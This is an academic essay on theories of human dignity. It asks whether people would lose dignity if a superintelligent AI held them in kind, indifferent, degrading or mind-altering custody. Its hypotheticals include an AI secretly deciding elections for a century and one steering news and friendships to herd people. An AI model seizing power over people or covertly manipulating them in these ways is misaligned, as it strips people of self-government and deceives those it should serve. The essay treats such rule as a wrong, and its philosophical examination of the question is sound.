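- *Bicycle theft.* Sheila locks her bicycle to a rack at work, and someone steals it. In the altered version she is disabled, the bicycle is an expensive one built specially for her, and the thief has planned the theft to take away her only means of getting about alone.
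- *Vandalism.* Teenagers throw a rock through the window of a closed shop. In the altered version they belong to the Ku Klux Klan, and the owners are a black family that has just moved to a mostly white neighbourhood.
- *Homicide.* Two armed robbers struggle with Charlie over his backpack, and one of them shoots him in the chest. In the altered version they make him kneel and shoot him from behind, as in an execution.

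All six are wrong and violate someone's rights, but Etinson thinks that only the altered versions are clear attacks on human dignity. If dignity were simply the status of someone who can be wronged, the plain theft would violate it too. Respect for autonomy also fails to explain the difference in Charlie's case, because either bullet kills him against his will. Etinson argues that the added details all degrade the victim, and he concludes that human dignity concerns people's basic social status as equals. A player who loses a football match 9–0 may be humiliated, but loses only some dignity as a footballer.

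The pairs are not perfectly controlled. The disabled Sheila loses much more than the other Sheila, and the kneeling Charlie has longer to be terrified, so some of our reaction may be to the extra harm or cruelty. The two broken windows match better, but a family the Klan has singled out also has more to fear. Still, fear alone would not explain why the reason for the attack seems to matter so much.

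Etinson describes three ways of degrading someone. The first is to hold them in contempt. He thinks equal status depends on how others see us, just as two people are really friends only if each regards the other as a friend. The second is to express contempt, even unintentionally, as a man might by telling a female colleague a sexist joke, or a government by forgetting to make its buildings accessible to disabled people. Finally, illness, bad luck or an enemy can take away the things that a society treats as signs of respectability, such as decent clothes, work, a home or independence.

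Etinson also argues that people can be degraded without knowing it. If a man's neighbour secretly detests him because of his race, that is a degrading fact about his life. Humiliation would be warranted if he found out, though Etinson doesn't think that victims ought to feel it. An English court held in 2005 that treatment can degrade an unconscious patient.

Suppose an AI has secretly decided every important election for a century, while everyone believes that they govern themselves. They have all the pride of free citizens, but on Etinson's test they may still be degraded, because it would make sense for them to feel humiliated if they found out.

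### Whose recognition counts in custody

Under a superintelligence that ruled kindly, people could remain fully equal to one another. A tenant could still take her landlord to court and win, and neither would be the other's superior. If dignity is a rank that requires only the recognition of other humans, they would not have lost any of it.

If equal standing requires law in Waldron's sense, whether people would lose it or only have it violated depends on how the AI intervenes. An AI that published its rules, heard appeals and gave reasons would be treating people much as he thinks law should. An AI that adjusted prices, news and friendships until nobody wanted what it disapproved of would be herding them, however gently. It might well prefer this method because it would avoid many disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related idea from the seventeenth-century jurist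 Samuel Pufendorf, that we treat people as accountable beings whenever we address a demand to them. Even a ruler who simply gives orders therefore treats people as accountable in a way that a ruler who only steers them does not.

Even an AI that ruled by law would deny people a secure part in public affairs. Waldron traces the vote to the nobleman's right to be heard in great affairs of state. He quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who imagined living under "a bevy of Platonic guardians" and thought he would miss having some part, at least in theory, in public affairs. Hand knew that his own vote decided nothing, but he valued being engaged with others in a common venture. People in an AI's kind custody would also be engaged in a common venture, but the AI could cancel it.

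An institution need not be a sham just because someone can overrule its decisions. Parliament abolished the Greater London Council in 1986, and Londoners were no less citizens afterwards, because they could vote for Parliament. People in a superintelligence's custody have no share in the power that rules them. They would lose their standing as joint rulers of their society but keep their standing as neighbours, litigants and colleagues.

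Etinson's account is harder to apply here. He lists powerlessness and dependence among the conditions that societies stigmatise, but these mark someone as inferior by comparison with others, and under a kind superintelligence every human would be equally powerless. The comparison would have to be with the AI, and whether a machine can humiliate anyone is a separate question.

An indifferent superintelligence might leave more of people's equal standing in place than a kind one does. Farmers in a valley warmed by the AI's power stations could run their own courts and assemblies for centuries without interference, although the AI could end all of it by moving the power stations. But if the AI kept people in a reserve and stored each of them separately, they would never meet anyone to be equal to. They might remember their former equality, and perhaps still have a claim to it, but they could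 no longer treat one another as equals, which is what gives people this standing.

An AI that held people in degrading custody would strip away their marks of status, and the captives might be the only ones who still recognised each other's standing. They could use each other's names, settle quarrels fairly and look away when someone washes. On Killmister's account, this would be enough to preserve their human dignity, but the AI would still damage their social dignity by making them live in ways they find shameful.

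Recognition from friends may not repair that damage. Killmister cites al-Rawi, who was tortured at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq and said he felt he had lost his dignity. He could not raise his head in his own house, and he broke off his engagement, though nothing suggests that his fiancée thought any less of him. His testimony is mainly about felt dignity, but it gives reason to doubt that captives who respect each other will come through unharmed.

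Mind-altering custody is the worst case for standing. As long as some people can still reason, they can keep treating the others as equals. Killmister suggests that humans who cannot follow a community's norms may have honorary membership. Waldron, borrowing from John Locke, compares children to the heirs of a title, who already have a dignity because of the rank they will one day hold. That comparison doesn't fit people whose reason the AI has permanently removed, since they will never hold that rank, but honorary membership could cover them. If the AI has altered everyone, however, nobody is left to grant that membership, and the whole population loses its standing. Lee and George would say that many of these people still had their full inner worth.

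### A rank that goes missing when people need it

The obvious objection to this view is that people appeal to dignity when others refuse to recognise it. Rozeboom points out that we often invoke someone's dignity to draw attention to something that survives their bad treatment. If dignity consisted in other people's respect, a prisoner whom nobody respected would have lost hers. The view is bleak, but it isn't held only by people who have lived comfortably. Jean Améry, who survived Auschwitz, thought that only society could grant dignity.

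The objection applies to the past as well. Killmister calls human dignity a fact about "our current world", which people brought about by creating a global human community. It seems to follow that a woman enslaved in 1750 had no human dignity for her owner to violate. Killmister could say that he wronged her terribly in other ways, but many people would want to say that he violated her dignity too. Turčan (2022), in *Kritika pojmu ľudskej dôstojnosti v koncepcii Suzy Killmisterovej*, similarly objects that Killmister's account is so relativistic that the idea of universal human rights could collapse.

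Killmister concedes that someone could in principle fail to receive dignity from any community, but replies that other theories do no better, because every feature impressive enough to command respect, such as reason, is missing in some humans. This is a fair point against Kant. It doesn't help much with custody, though, because most people in custody would still have their reason, but their recognition would be in doubt.

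Colin Bird tries to turn the objection against those who make it. A review in Law & Liberty quotes his argument that if slaves already have their dignity "whole and entire", and nothing their society does can take it away, it is hard to see how an appeal to dignity can count against slavery. Bird (2021) therefore treats dignity as a social relation rather than inherent worth. But a slave can complain that others withhold treatment they owe her, much as a lender can complain of not being repaid, and her complaint depends on her having dignity.

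Rozeboom describes a kind of standing that is harder to lose. There might be norms of respect that we have to apply to ourselves simply because we are creatures to whom such norms apply at all, though he doesn't claim that there are. If there are, nobody could take this dignity from a person without destroying the agency that makes them such a creature. It would survive the first three kinds of custody and probably end in the fourth, as dignity in Kant's sense does.

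A simpler reply is to separate having a rank from having a claim to one. A stateless refugee's complaint is that she has no citizenship. People in custody could likewise lose their standing but keep a claim to it, which the AI would violate every day. This seems the best reply, but the claim has to rest on something other than the recognition they lack.

Waldron leaves open two possible grounds for people's equal rank. He accepts that people might have this rank because of their worth, though he insists that rank and worth differ. He also describes Hannah Arendt's account of ancient Athens, where free men treated one another as political equals because this made a certain kind of community possible, not because they believed they were equal by nature. If equality serves only that purpose, people's claim to it weakens once an AI has made such a community impossible. If the claim rests on worth,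 it doesn't weaken, but then inner worth explains why losing rank is a wrong.

### Inferiority without dignity

Andrea Sangiovanni doubts that we need dignity at all. In *Humanity Without Dignity* (2017), he starts by asking when and why it is wrong to treat people as inferiors. His examples include treating adults as children, treating people as animals or tools, and stigmatising them. At their worst, he argues, these are forms of social cruelty, in which someone exploits another person's vulnerability in order to attack their capacity to develop and maintain an integral sense of self. That capacity includes some control over how we present ourselves to others, which is why stripping a prisoner in front of a crowd is so cruel.

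This account avoids the problem of missing recognition, because a captive whom nobody respects still has a sense of self for the captor to attack. It also plausibly explains why making Charlie kneel is worse than shooting him in a struggle. Degrading custody would be cruel in Sangiovanni's sense if the AI can be cruel, and mind-altering custody would destroy the sense of self that such cruelty attacks.

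Kind custody might amount to treating adults as children, since every choice they made would stand only because the AI permitted it. But plenty of people might live under it with their sense of self intact, and they would have little to complain of on this ground. They would have to object instead that the AI had no right to rule them. The population whose elections the AI had secretly decided for a century is a harder case for Sangiovanni than for Etinson. Their sense of themselves as free citizens would be strong but false, and it isn't clear that keeping the secret attacks it.

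## Capability accounts of dignity

People ruled by a benevolent superintelligence might keep their inner worth, treat one another as equals and feel no humiliation, yet still lack something that dignity requires. Capability theorists look for what is missing by asking what each person is actually able to do and be. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the best-known theory connecting these abilities with dignity. She thinks that misfortune can't take away people's dignity, but that a life without certain opportunities is not worthy of that dignity.

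### Capabilities and the threshold

A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something if one chooses. The economist Amartya Sen compares someone who is starving with someone who is fasting. Neither is eating, but the person fasting could eat. People can therefore have a capability without using it. In *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2008) wants governments to make sure that everyone can vote, for instance, but not to force the Old Order Amish, whose religion opposes voting, to vote.

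*Creating Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2011) distinguishes three levels of capability. Basic capabilities are the inborn faculties that make later training possible. Internal capabilities are trained abilities, and combined capabilities are trained abilities together with circumstances that let people use them. A baby has the basic capability for political argument and a good journalist has the internal one, but she lacks the combined one if her government jails its critics. An AI could therefore take away many of her combined capabilities without touching her mind or body.

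Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, all of them combined capabilities, ranging from life and bodily health to play and political control. She holds that respect for human dignity requires raising every citizen above an ample threshold in all ten. A surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another, so a state can't compensate a man for banning his religion by giving him a bigger house.

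Nussbaum's argument for her list of ten capabilities starts from the idea that humans have worth because of their capacities for activity and striving. These capacities need room to develop, and a life that gives them none is like a prison. This doesn't apply to every capacity, since nobody owes a child the chance to become cruel, or to learn to whistle "Yankee Doodle" while standing on her head. A capability belongs on the list only if there is an argument that a life without it would fall short of human dignity. The ten are parts of a dignified life, not just means to one. Formosa and Mackenzie, in *Nussbaum, Kant, and the Capabilities Approach to Dignity*, quote her description of them as "ways of realizing a life with human dignity".

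Nussbaum gives a special role to practical reason and affiliation because she thinks all the other capabilities should involve them. If people are well nourished but have no say in what they eat or how they look after their health, they are being cared for like infants.

### What misfortune does to dignity

The Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome would have thought that dignity requires little on this list. They believed that reason gives every human being boundless worth, and that everything necessary for a good life is within a person's own control. Adam Schulman writes in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008) that dignity was as possible for the slave Epictetus as for the emperor Marcus Aurelius. The Stoics held that health, friends and even one's own children had no true worth by comparison. Cicero describes a father who, when told that his child had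 died, calmly replied that he already knew his child was mortal.

Nussbaum objects that people with dignity of the Stoic kind need nothing from politics. The Stoics held that a slave's soul is always free, so they did not oppose slavery, yet they also said that respect for human dignity forbids masters to beat slaves or use them sexually. She finds this inconsistent, because if only the soul matters, it is hard to see what harm a beating does. A consistent Stoic would have to say that people caged by an AI lacked nothing important.

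Nussbaum understands why the Stoics held that a person's worth survives any misfortune and is enough on its own. If bad luck could reduce a person's worth, the healthy and well-born would be worth more than the sick and hungry. People who suffer injustice may also resent being described as helpless, and prefer to say that they are complete as they are. Nussbaum agrees that this worth survives any misfortune, but denies that having it is enough.

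Nussbaum holds that deprivation leaves the claims of dignity unanswered but does not remove or damage dignity itself. In the later book, she writes that people in terrible conditions still have their dignity, but it is like a promissory note that nobody has paid. In the earlier essay, she says that rape "does not remove or even damage dignity, but it violates it". She therefore agrees with those who believe in inner worth that people treated in these ways do not lose their dignity.

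She also thinks that some violations go deeper than others. Preventing people from using abilities they have resembles imprisonment. Stunting or warping those abilities is worse, as rape is worse than robbery, because it affects a person's inner life. On this view, an AI that closed the universities would do less damage than one that raised children never to ask questions.

If people are entitled to certain capabilities, someone must have a duty to secure them. Nussbaum assigns this duty chiefly to government, by which she means the basic structure of society. Under a superintelligence's rule, human governments might still run hospitals and schools, but they couldn't guarantee anyone's capabilities against interference by the AI. Only the AI could do that, so either it owes people this guarantee or no one able to provide it has a duty to do so.

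### The ten capabilities in kind custody

If a kind AI had custody of people, everything they had would depend on it, so marking all ten capabilities "by permission" would be accurate but uninformative. Needing permission diminishes some things more than others. For example, being allowed to speak is less than having a right to speak, while a card game is still a game even if the AI could have stopped it.

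In the table, "met" means that people fully have the capability for as long as the AI leaves them alone. "By permission" means that Nussbaum's description includes a guarantee or a long-term prospect, for which people can rely only on the AI's forbearance. "Missing" means that they lack the capability even while the AI is kind.

| Capability | What it includes | In kind custody |
| --- | --- | --- |
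| Life | Living to a normal old age | By permission, for decades at a time |
| Bodily health | Good health, food and shelter | Met |
| Bodily integrity | Free movement, security against assault, choice about sex and children | By permission, since nobody can protect people from the AI |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, art, and guarantees of free expression and worship | By permission, since no guarantee binds the AI |
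| Emotions | Love, grief, gratitude and anger, without blighting fear | Met, unless people live in fear of the AI |
| Practical reason | Forming a view of the good and planning one's life, with liberty of conscience | By permission, since the AI can cancel any plan |
| Affiliation | Living with others as an equal, with freedom of assembly | Met in private life, by permission in public |
| Other species | Living with concern for animals, plants and nature | Met |
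| Play | Laughter and recreation | Met |
| Control over one's environment | Political: taking an effective part in the choices that govern one's life. Material: property and work | Political: missing. Material: by permission |

Some of these marks are debatable, and an optimist might mark life as "met". But Nussbaum requires all ten capabilities, so people in kind custody fall below her threshold if even one is missing, and political control seems to be. They hold elections, but Nussbaum requires effective participation in the choices that govern one's life, and they never get to vote on whether the AI should rule, which is the choice that governs their lives most.

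Nussbaum also says that unequal political rights insult those who get less, as would happen if women got half as many votes as men. That objection doesn't apply here, because every human has the same vote. The problem is that all the votes are equally weak.

Because the humans lack political control, they also have much else only by permission. Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit, whose work Nussbaum draws on, call a deprivation a corrosive disadvantage if it has especially large effects in other areas of life. A woman who suffers domestic violence, for example, can lose her health, friendships and job as well as her safety. Similarly, people who can't check their ruler can't secure their property, newspapers or children's schooling.

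Nussbaum doesn't look down on people who prefer to live in an authoritarian religious community or in the army, since she values the opportunity to make choices more than the habit of making them. But people who chose to live in a superintelligence's custody, unlike most monks, could not later leave. Nussbaum adds that virtually everyone who uses the capability approach would prohibit slavery, even under a voluntary contract.

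### Whether permission is enough

A capability that someone else can take away at will may not be a capability. Nussbaum discusses a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat, whom she calls Vasanti. Vasanti had left an abusive husband and depended on a loan from her brothers. The money gave her opportunities for health and work, but her brothers could demand repayment or turn her out of the house whenever they liked. A later loan from a women's organisation, SEWA, freed her from depending on them, because she could keep it as long as she worked regularly and made the payments.

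Nussbaum judges that Vasanti had these capabilities while she owed her brothers money, but that they were not secure. Public policy should therefore provide what Wolff and De-Shalit call capability security, so that people can count on their capabilities in future. Wolff and De-Shalit found that this security was overwhelmingly important to new immigrants in Britain and Israel, whose worries about the future affected their ability to use and enjoy everything else.

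Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, is stricter. Qizilbash's *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* discusses Pettit's example of Nora, the wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her in most things, but Pettit considers her unfree because she can make her choices only with his permission. Pettit (2001) closely connects Sen's idea of capability with this kind of freedom. If he is right, most of the entries marked "by permission" should be marked "missing", and perhaps some of those marked "met" as well.

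The two positions give different answers if the AI is reliable. Suppose it has left people's farms, churches and newspapers alone for eight hundred years, during which human governments would probably have confiscated or closed many of them. People in this custody may be more secure than anyone alive today if security means a well-founded expectation of keeping these things, but they have no security if it means that nobody has the power to take them away.

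Nussbaum's text supports both readings. She describes security partly in terms of reasonable expectations, but also asks how far each capability is protected from "the whims of the market or from power politics". She recommends constitutions that are hard to amend, backed by accessible courts and trustworthy judges. She insists that security is objective, so a government that bewitches people into feeling secure hasn't provided it. People in custody can't check the AI, so they would find it very hard to tell whether they were secure or bewitched. Eight centuries of good behaviour is decent evidence that they are secure, but an AI with a reason to wait might have behaved just as well.

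The AI might also give people whatever they would have chosen without letting them choose it. Pettit describes two ways in which someone can be decisive between two options. She can make the choice herself, or the result can depend on what she would have chosen. A superintelligence could presumably predict a family's choice of house, school and holiday better than the family could explain it, and arrange everything before they asked. The family would be decisive in the second, weaker sense, and would probably be very happy with the results. But Nussbaum describes a capability as an opportunity to select, and the family would no longer be selecting its house, school or holiday.

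### Why power belongs to a dignified condition

Gilabert borrows much of Nussbaum's account but says more about power. He defines an agent's power over an outcome as the extent to which the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. A capability is therefore a kind of power, and someone who lacks power over her own life can't fully enjoy a dignified condition, or condition-dignity.

He gives two reasons. First, power protects people. Workers who can form unions can bargain for bearable conditions, and citizens who can vote can stop their rulers from oppressing or ignoring them. Without political equality, some people live at the mercy of the more powerful. Second, power has value in itself, because giving people a share in collective decisions recognises their capacity to judge how to organise their lives together, and treating them as political inferiors does not.

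A perfectly reliable and generous AI would weaken the argument from protection, since people would have nothing to protect themselves from, but it wouldn't affect the argument from recognition. People ruled by such an AI would still have the capacity to govern themselves, and the AI would be treating that capacity as something it could overrule at will.

But Gilabert does not think that depending on others is undignified. Nobody can be completely independent, and sometimes we can't even give a stronger party a self-interested reason to help us, so he wants people to combine power with solidarity and to leave room for "dignified vulnerability". A man recovering from a stroke may depend on nurses to wash and feed him without losing condition-dignity. But he can complain to the hospital, and his family can move him to another one. In custody everyone would be like a patient with kind nurses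 and no one to complain to. They would have to rely on solidarity alone, which Gilabert wants combined with power.

### Indifferent and degrading custody

Farmers living off the waste heat of an indifferent AI's power stations might score fairly well on day-to-day political control, since nobody overrules their assemblies. They would probably do worse on health, because they would have no superintelligent doctors. They would have their capabilities by luck rather than by permission, because the AI has never considered whether to allow them. If the AI instead stored people apart from one another as a reserve, they would lack nearly every capability on the list, including affiliation, however well it fed them.

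People in degrading custody would fall below the threshold for almost every capability. Nussbaum treats humiliation as the one area where governments shouldn't offer a choice. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, then treats those who hand it back with respect and humiliates those who keep it. She thinks nobody should have to pay even a penny for respect. Children born in degrading custody would be worse off than adults who remembered something else, because squalor and fear could stunt their abilities before they could use them.

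### Captive animals

Nussbaum thinks a captive can be safe and well fed and still lack a life worthy of its kind, a claim for which zoos provide a rough test. She argues that animals, like humans, have capacities they strive to exercise in a way of life characteristic of their species. Their lives therefore have dignity too, and respecting it means at least not obstructing their flourishing. By this standard, an elephant with plenty of hay but no herd and nowhere to walk does not have a life worthy of an elephant.

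Lori Gruen, in the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011), discusses a Moscow Circus bear that wore a frilly apron and walked around the ring on its hind legs, pushing a toy baby carriage. She thinks making an animal look ridiculous in this way violates its dignity. Gruen has doubts about Nussbaum's appeal to innate capacities and puts more weight on control. In her view, we dignify animals when we respect their behaviour as meaningful to them and recognise that their lives are theirs to live, an idea she elsewhere calls "wild dignity". She regards stopping them from controlling their own lives as domination, which violates their dignity even if they don't obviously suffer.

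These two tests give different results for kind custody. People there would do nearly everything characteristic of humans, such as marrying, arguing, farming and writing novels. They would fail Nussbaum's test for animals only if self-government is part of our characteristic form of life. They would fail Gruen's test either way, because their lives would not be fully theirs to live. In an interview with Marshall, in *philosophy of captivity*, Gruen mentions the idea that endangered animals are in a sense captives even in the wild, because humans control their freedom. A rhinoceros in a well-guarded national park is probably the closest animal parallel to a person in kind custody.

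The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane, whom Gruen quotes, sees nothing wrong with painless captivity for most animals. They can make choices, but they can't frame, revise and pursue a conception of a good life, so he thinks they have no interest in liberty for its own sake. Even if Cochrane is right about animals, his argument counts against holding humans captive, because most people can do all three. A superintelligence might find our life plans as simple as we find a squirrel's, but Cochrane's standard would still protect us because it depends only on whether we have these abilities.

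Gruen rejects the defence that captives are better off, which slave owners also used, but she doesn't condemn all captivity. Whales and elephants can't thrive in it, she told Marshall, while dogs and chimpanzees can have meaningful lives if their conditions are right and people respect them. Many chimpanzees have no alternative, because their families have been captive for five or six generations and they have nowhere safe to go. She asks whether captivity can promote captives' dignity while still denying them some freedoms. Humans born into the sixth generation of a superintelligence's kind custody might want an answer to that question more than proof that their ancestors should have avoided captivity.

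The example of dogs is less comforting, because people bred them to live with us. If a worthy life is whatever suits a creature's kind, an AI could breed humans suited to custody and then give them a life worthy of what they had become. Nussbaum answers, at least for humans, that her list of capabilities is ethical from the start and that she doesn't derive what is valuable from human nature. On this view, a population that no longer wanted to plan its own life would still be missing something valuable.

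### Degrees, disability and ordinary wrongs

Capabilities come in degrees, so a critic might suspect that dignity does too, and that a prisoner has less of it than a senator. Nussbaum can reply that everyone has equal dignity and that people's lives differ only in how well they fit it.

The threshold is a bigger problem. She leaves each nation to set it through its constitution and political process, at a level that is ambitious but not utopian. In custody, the AI controls that process and could have the threshold lowered. The AI could still give people political control by giving up its own power, so its refusal would not make such control a utopian demand, though its defenders might argue that the demand has become utopian because no human government could meet it.

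Nussbaum once based political entitlements on a set of basic capabilities, which risked excluding people with severe mental disabilities. She now says that any child of human parents who has any of a wide range of basic capacities, such as the capacity for love, has full and equal dignity. Everyone also gets the same ten entitlements. For example, a woman who can't choose a candidate still has a vote, which her guardian casts in line with her preferences as far as possible.

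Nussbaum still denies equal dignity to people in a persistent vegetative state and to infants born without most of their brains, because she sees no striving in them. Diana Schaub objects, in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Commentary on Nussbaum, Shell, and Kass* (2008), that this treats humanity as something people acquire rather than something they have from conception to death. The exclusion is narrow, but anyone who thinks that being human is enough for equal dignity will reject it. If an AI altered the minds of people in its custody, though, Nussbaum's test would be much more inclusive than one based on reason. People left unable to reason would keep their full dignity as long as they could still love someone or reach for something they wanted.

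Etinson challenges theories that reduce dignity to autonomy or capability, because an ordinary bicycle theft makes it harder for the victim to get around but doesn't attack her dignity. Nussbaum seems to partly agree. She says robbery and rape both damage a person, but describes only rape as violating a woman's dignity. Gilabert also treats capabilities as only part of the basis of human rights, because a right such as due process depends on fairness.

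Nussbaum and Etinson mostly answer different questions. She asks what a life worthy of dignity contains, and he asks which acts attack dignity. People held in kind custody by an AI would be below her threshold whatever the AI thought of them, but whether it had degraded them may depend on its reasons. An AI that kept its veto because it considered humans unfit to govern themselves would be treating them as inferiors, while one that kept it only to stop them from building a second, more dangerous AI might not be.

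## Human dignity and being the highest species on Earth

An AI that ruled humans because it thought it could govern much better than they could might well be right. This hardly matters to someone who bases dignity on inner worth, equal standing or capabilities, since people can have these without being the cleverest beings on Earth. But some defenders of human dignity think that part of it comes from being above everything else alive, and a superintelligence could end that part just by existing.

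### Kateb on status and stature

In a summary of his book *Human Dignity*, George Kateb (2011) divides human dignity into the equal status of individuals and the stature of the human species, which he considers superior to that of every other species. He calls dignity an existential idea rather than a moral one. It concerns recognising what people and humanity are, while he sees the aim of morality as preventing or reducing suffering.

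Kateb wants a purely secular defence, so he has to find the source of stature in humans themselves. He finds it in language, which lets people create and re-create a second world alongside the natural one. He infers that humans are only partly natural and therefore free, creative and continuously unpredictable. He judges that being the only partly non-natural species is enough to make humanity the highest. Doomen (2012), in *Book review of Human Dignity, George Kateb*, objects that a species can be unique, as the platypus is, without being elevated.

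The idea that humans have a dignity other animals lack is much older. Cicero thought that people can develop through study and reflection, while cattle follow their senses, and that sensual pleasure is therefore unworthy of human dignity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Darwall reads this as a standard for people to live up to, not as a basis for claims against each other. An AI couldn't take this kind of dignity from people by being cleverer than them. People in kind custody who gave up study for a life of pleasure would be responsible for falling short of it themselves.

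Cicero also believed that the gods had reason, and medieval Christians placed angels above humans. So for much of history, praising humanity's high place did not mean putting humans at the top. Kateb leaves out the gods and angels, which makes his version more vulnerable to a superintelligence than theirs. He seems to have seen the risk, because he described humanity as "the highest species on earth—so far" (quoted by Doomen).

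### Surpassed without being ruled

Suppose engineers build a superintelligence that has no power over anyone. It does mathematics, writes novels and talks to anyone who calls, and the staff can switch it off whenever they like. Nobody is in custody, but humans are no longer the greatest thinkers on Earth. If their stature depended on that rank, they have lost it by being surpassed, and they would regain it if someone switched the machine off.

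Losing the highest rank on Earth is also a loss without a violation. When a better violinist moves to a village, the woman who used to be its best player loses her rank, but the newcomer hasn't wronged her. Humans would lose their rank whether the AI's custody was kind, indifferent or degrading, so that loss can't explain why one form of custody is worse than another. Custody that altered human minds would take away more than rank. If the AI bred people who could not learn language, the species would also lose the feature that, in Kateb's view, raised it above dogs.

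Machines that hold conversations are already a problem for Kateb's appeal to language. He could reply that humans made these machines, just as they made cathedrals. Doomen quotes him as saying that great achievements testify to human stature, and building a superior mind would surely be one of the greatest. This is a good reply for the first such mind, but it gets weaker as the AI designs its own successors and they make discoveries that humans may be proud of but had no part in.

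A superintelligence might also predict people much better than they can predict each other. This would be evidence against the unpredictability Kateb admires, but perhaps weaker evidence against freedom, because a woman who always returns a lost wallet is easy to predict and still does it freely.

Kateb also argues, against people who think the Earth would be better off without us, that only the human mind can be the steward of nature. A steward preserves what it can, but also learns the truth about the universe, admires it and wonders at it. Kateb's claim depends on there being no other minds, or none that we can reach, and a superintelligence that talked to us would break that condition. It could know far more about nature than we do, and if it held us in custody, it would decide whether we preserved any of it. But people could still admire a forest, and their admiration would be worth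 no less because something else admired it too.

In *Human Indignity*, Yampolskiy (2018) claims that if AIs become more intelligent than humans and outcompete them at work and in everything else they care about, being relegated to an inferior place in the world would itself be an indignity. He also predicts that dominant AIs would grant themselves special rights and cut back human ones, citing our "feeblemindedness". Cutting back people's rights is something an AI does to them, and several accounts of dignity can condemn it. But being worse than a machine at chess or surgery is a fact about ability. Many people's felt dignity would probably suffer, but being outperformed doesn't mean that anyone has treated them as inferiors.

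Another of Yampolskiy's examples confirms that superiority isn't what makes something an indignity. Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot called Sophia, which outraged feminist scholars because the country was notorious for its unequal treatment of women. Sophia did not have a superior mind. The insult was that a government was willing to honour a machine while denying women equality, which is a matter of equal standing.

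### Dignity without supremacy

Whether the loss of stature affects how anyone should treat people depends on how Kateb's theory connects the status of individuals to the stature of the species. Remy Debes (2011), reviewing Kateb's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes its statement that everyone deserves treatment "consonant with the high worth of the species". If "high" means higher than anything else on Earth, then switching on a superintelligent computer in Finland reduces what a jailer in Ohio owes his prisoners, which is absurd. If the species has a high worth whatever else exists, the jailer owes them as much as before, and whether humans are the highest species makes no difference to them. Kateb would do best to say that individuals keep their status whatever happens to the stature of the species.

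Debes thinks that a theory of dignity needs to explain only what is distinctive about being human, not why humans are superior. This helps, but "distinctive" can mean two things. If it means that only humans have a certain feature, a machine could end our distinction by acquiring that feature. If it means that humans have a special kind of value, other than usefulness or price, others can have it too without reducing ours.

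Etinson prefers a conception of dignity that non-humans can share. He calls human supremacy a "wonderful piece of self-flattery" and says that nothing in the concept of human dignity commits us to it. Chickens may have a chicken dignity that rivals ours, even if it doesn't include a right to vote. In *On 'aristocratic' dignity*, a reply to Sangiovanni, Etinson (2019) compares the elevation involved to honour or respectability, which everyone can have. This comparison addresses the worry that a high rank might mean little if nobody is below it. He describes human dignity as a lower limit beneath which people's social conditions must not sink. An AI's far higher standing does not change that limit.

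The political philosopher Will Kymlicka (2017) argues that defending human rights by ranking humans above animals is philosophically suspect and politically self-defeating. Some campaigners have used the ranking to protect minorities, hoping that a sharp line between humans and animals will stop anyone from treating people as animals. In *Rethinking Human Rights for a More-Than-Human World*, Kymlicka (2024) argues that the evidence contradicts this hope. In one kind of experiment, participants who read a newspaper story about human superiority over animals expressed more prejudice against human outgroups, while those who read that animals share valued traits and emotions with us became more likely to treat outgroups as equals.

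Reactions to a newspaper story don't show how a society would behave over generations, let alone how an AI would. But Kymlicka's case against supremacy also applies to superintelligence. If humans may use animals as resources because humans are superior, then a superintelligence has the same reason to use humans.

Pablo Gilabert agrees with Kymlicka about supremacy but wants to keep dignity. In *Inclusive Dignity*, he imagines that we believe humans have dignity because of some feature, and then discover that an animal has it too. A defender of what he calls exclusionary dignity will decide that the feature can't have been the basis of dignity. Gilabert would conclude that the animal also has dignity. He thinks recognising dignity in beings we had ignored is a mark of moral progress. By the same reasoning, an AI with the right features would have dignity, and humans would have exactly as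 much as before.

### Falling back on consciousness

Kateb's defenders could instead look for something that a superintelligence lacks, and the best candidate is conscious experience. An AI without it might catalogue the stars and prove every theorem that humans can understand, along with many that they can't, but it would not wonder at the stars or enjoy the theorems. Humans would then remain the only stewards of nature in Kateb's full sense.

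The idea that humans would rank above an AI without consciousness has some support. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, assumes that such an AI would fall far short of being a person. Justice Everywhere's *Human dignity doesn't make sense* argues that sentience is valuable because it lets experiences matter to us, but it also recommends taking animal dignity far more seriously. Pigs are conscious too, so Kateb would need to combine consciousness with language. Only humans would then have both, since pigs lack language and the AI might lack consciousness.

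The combination would restore humanity's uniqueness only while the AI remained unconscious. Even John Searle and Roger Penrose, perhaps the best-known sceptics about conscious computers, allow that a future AI of a very different design might be conscious. An upgrade could then end humanity's stature. Schwitzgebel thinks we are likely to build systems that some reasonable people consider persons and others consider mere machines, so people might argue for decades about whether humanity had lost that stature.

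Gilabert's example also raises a doubt about the motive for this move. If someone bases human greatness on reason until machines reason, then on language until machines talk, and finally on consciousness, it begins to look as though they decided that humans were the greatest before they had a reason. Consciousness may still be a good basis for moral concern, and probably a better one than intellect. But it was one before anyone worried about machines, and it doesn't depend on humans being the highest species.

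### Whether anything can rank above persons

People can have dignity without being superior to anyone, but a superior being might still deserve more consideration than they do. We would save a baby from a burning house before a dog, and Schwitzgebel asks whether we should likewise let others save a superhuman AI before us. Such an AI would resemble humans in all morally relevant respects but vastly exceed them in at least one. It might be capable of a trillion times as much pleasure as any human, or have achievements and relationships as far beyond our understanding as cryptocurrency is beyond a sea turtle's. He doesn't decide whether we should yield to such a being, perhaps even giving up equal representation in government, or stand beside it as equals.

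On the threshold view, every being that qualifies as a person has the same moral status, and nothing has a higher one. Allen Buchanan defended this view in a 2009 article about biologically enhanced humans. He argued that if status depends on something like the capacity to give and respond to moral reasons, a being that does this better than we do isn't more of a person. A superintelligence could therefore have the same moral status as humans, but not a higher one.

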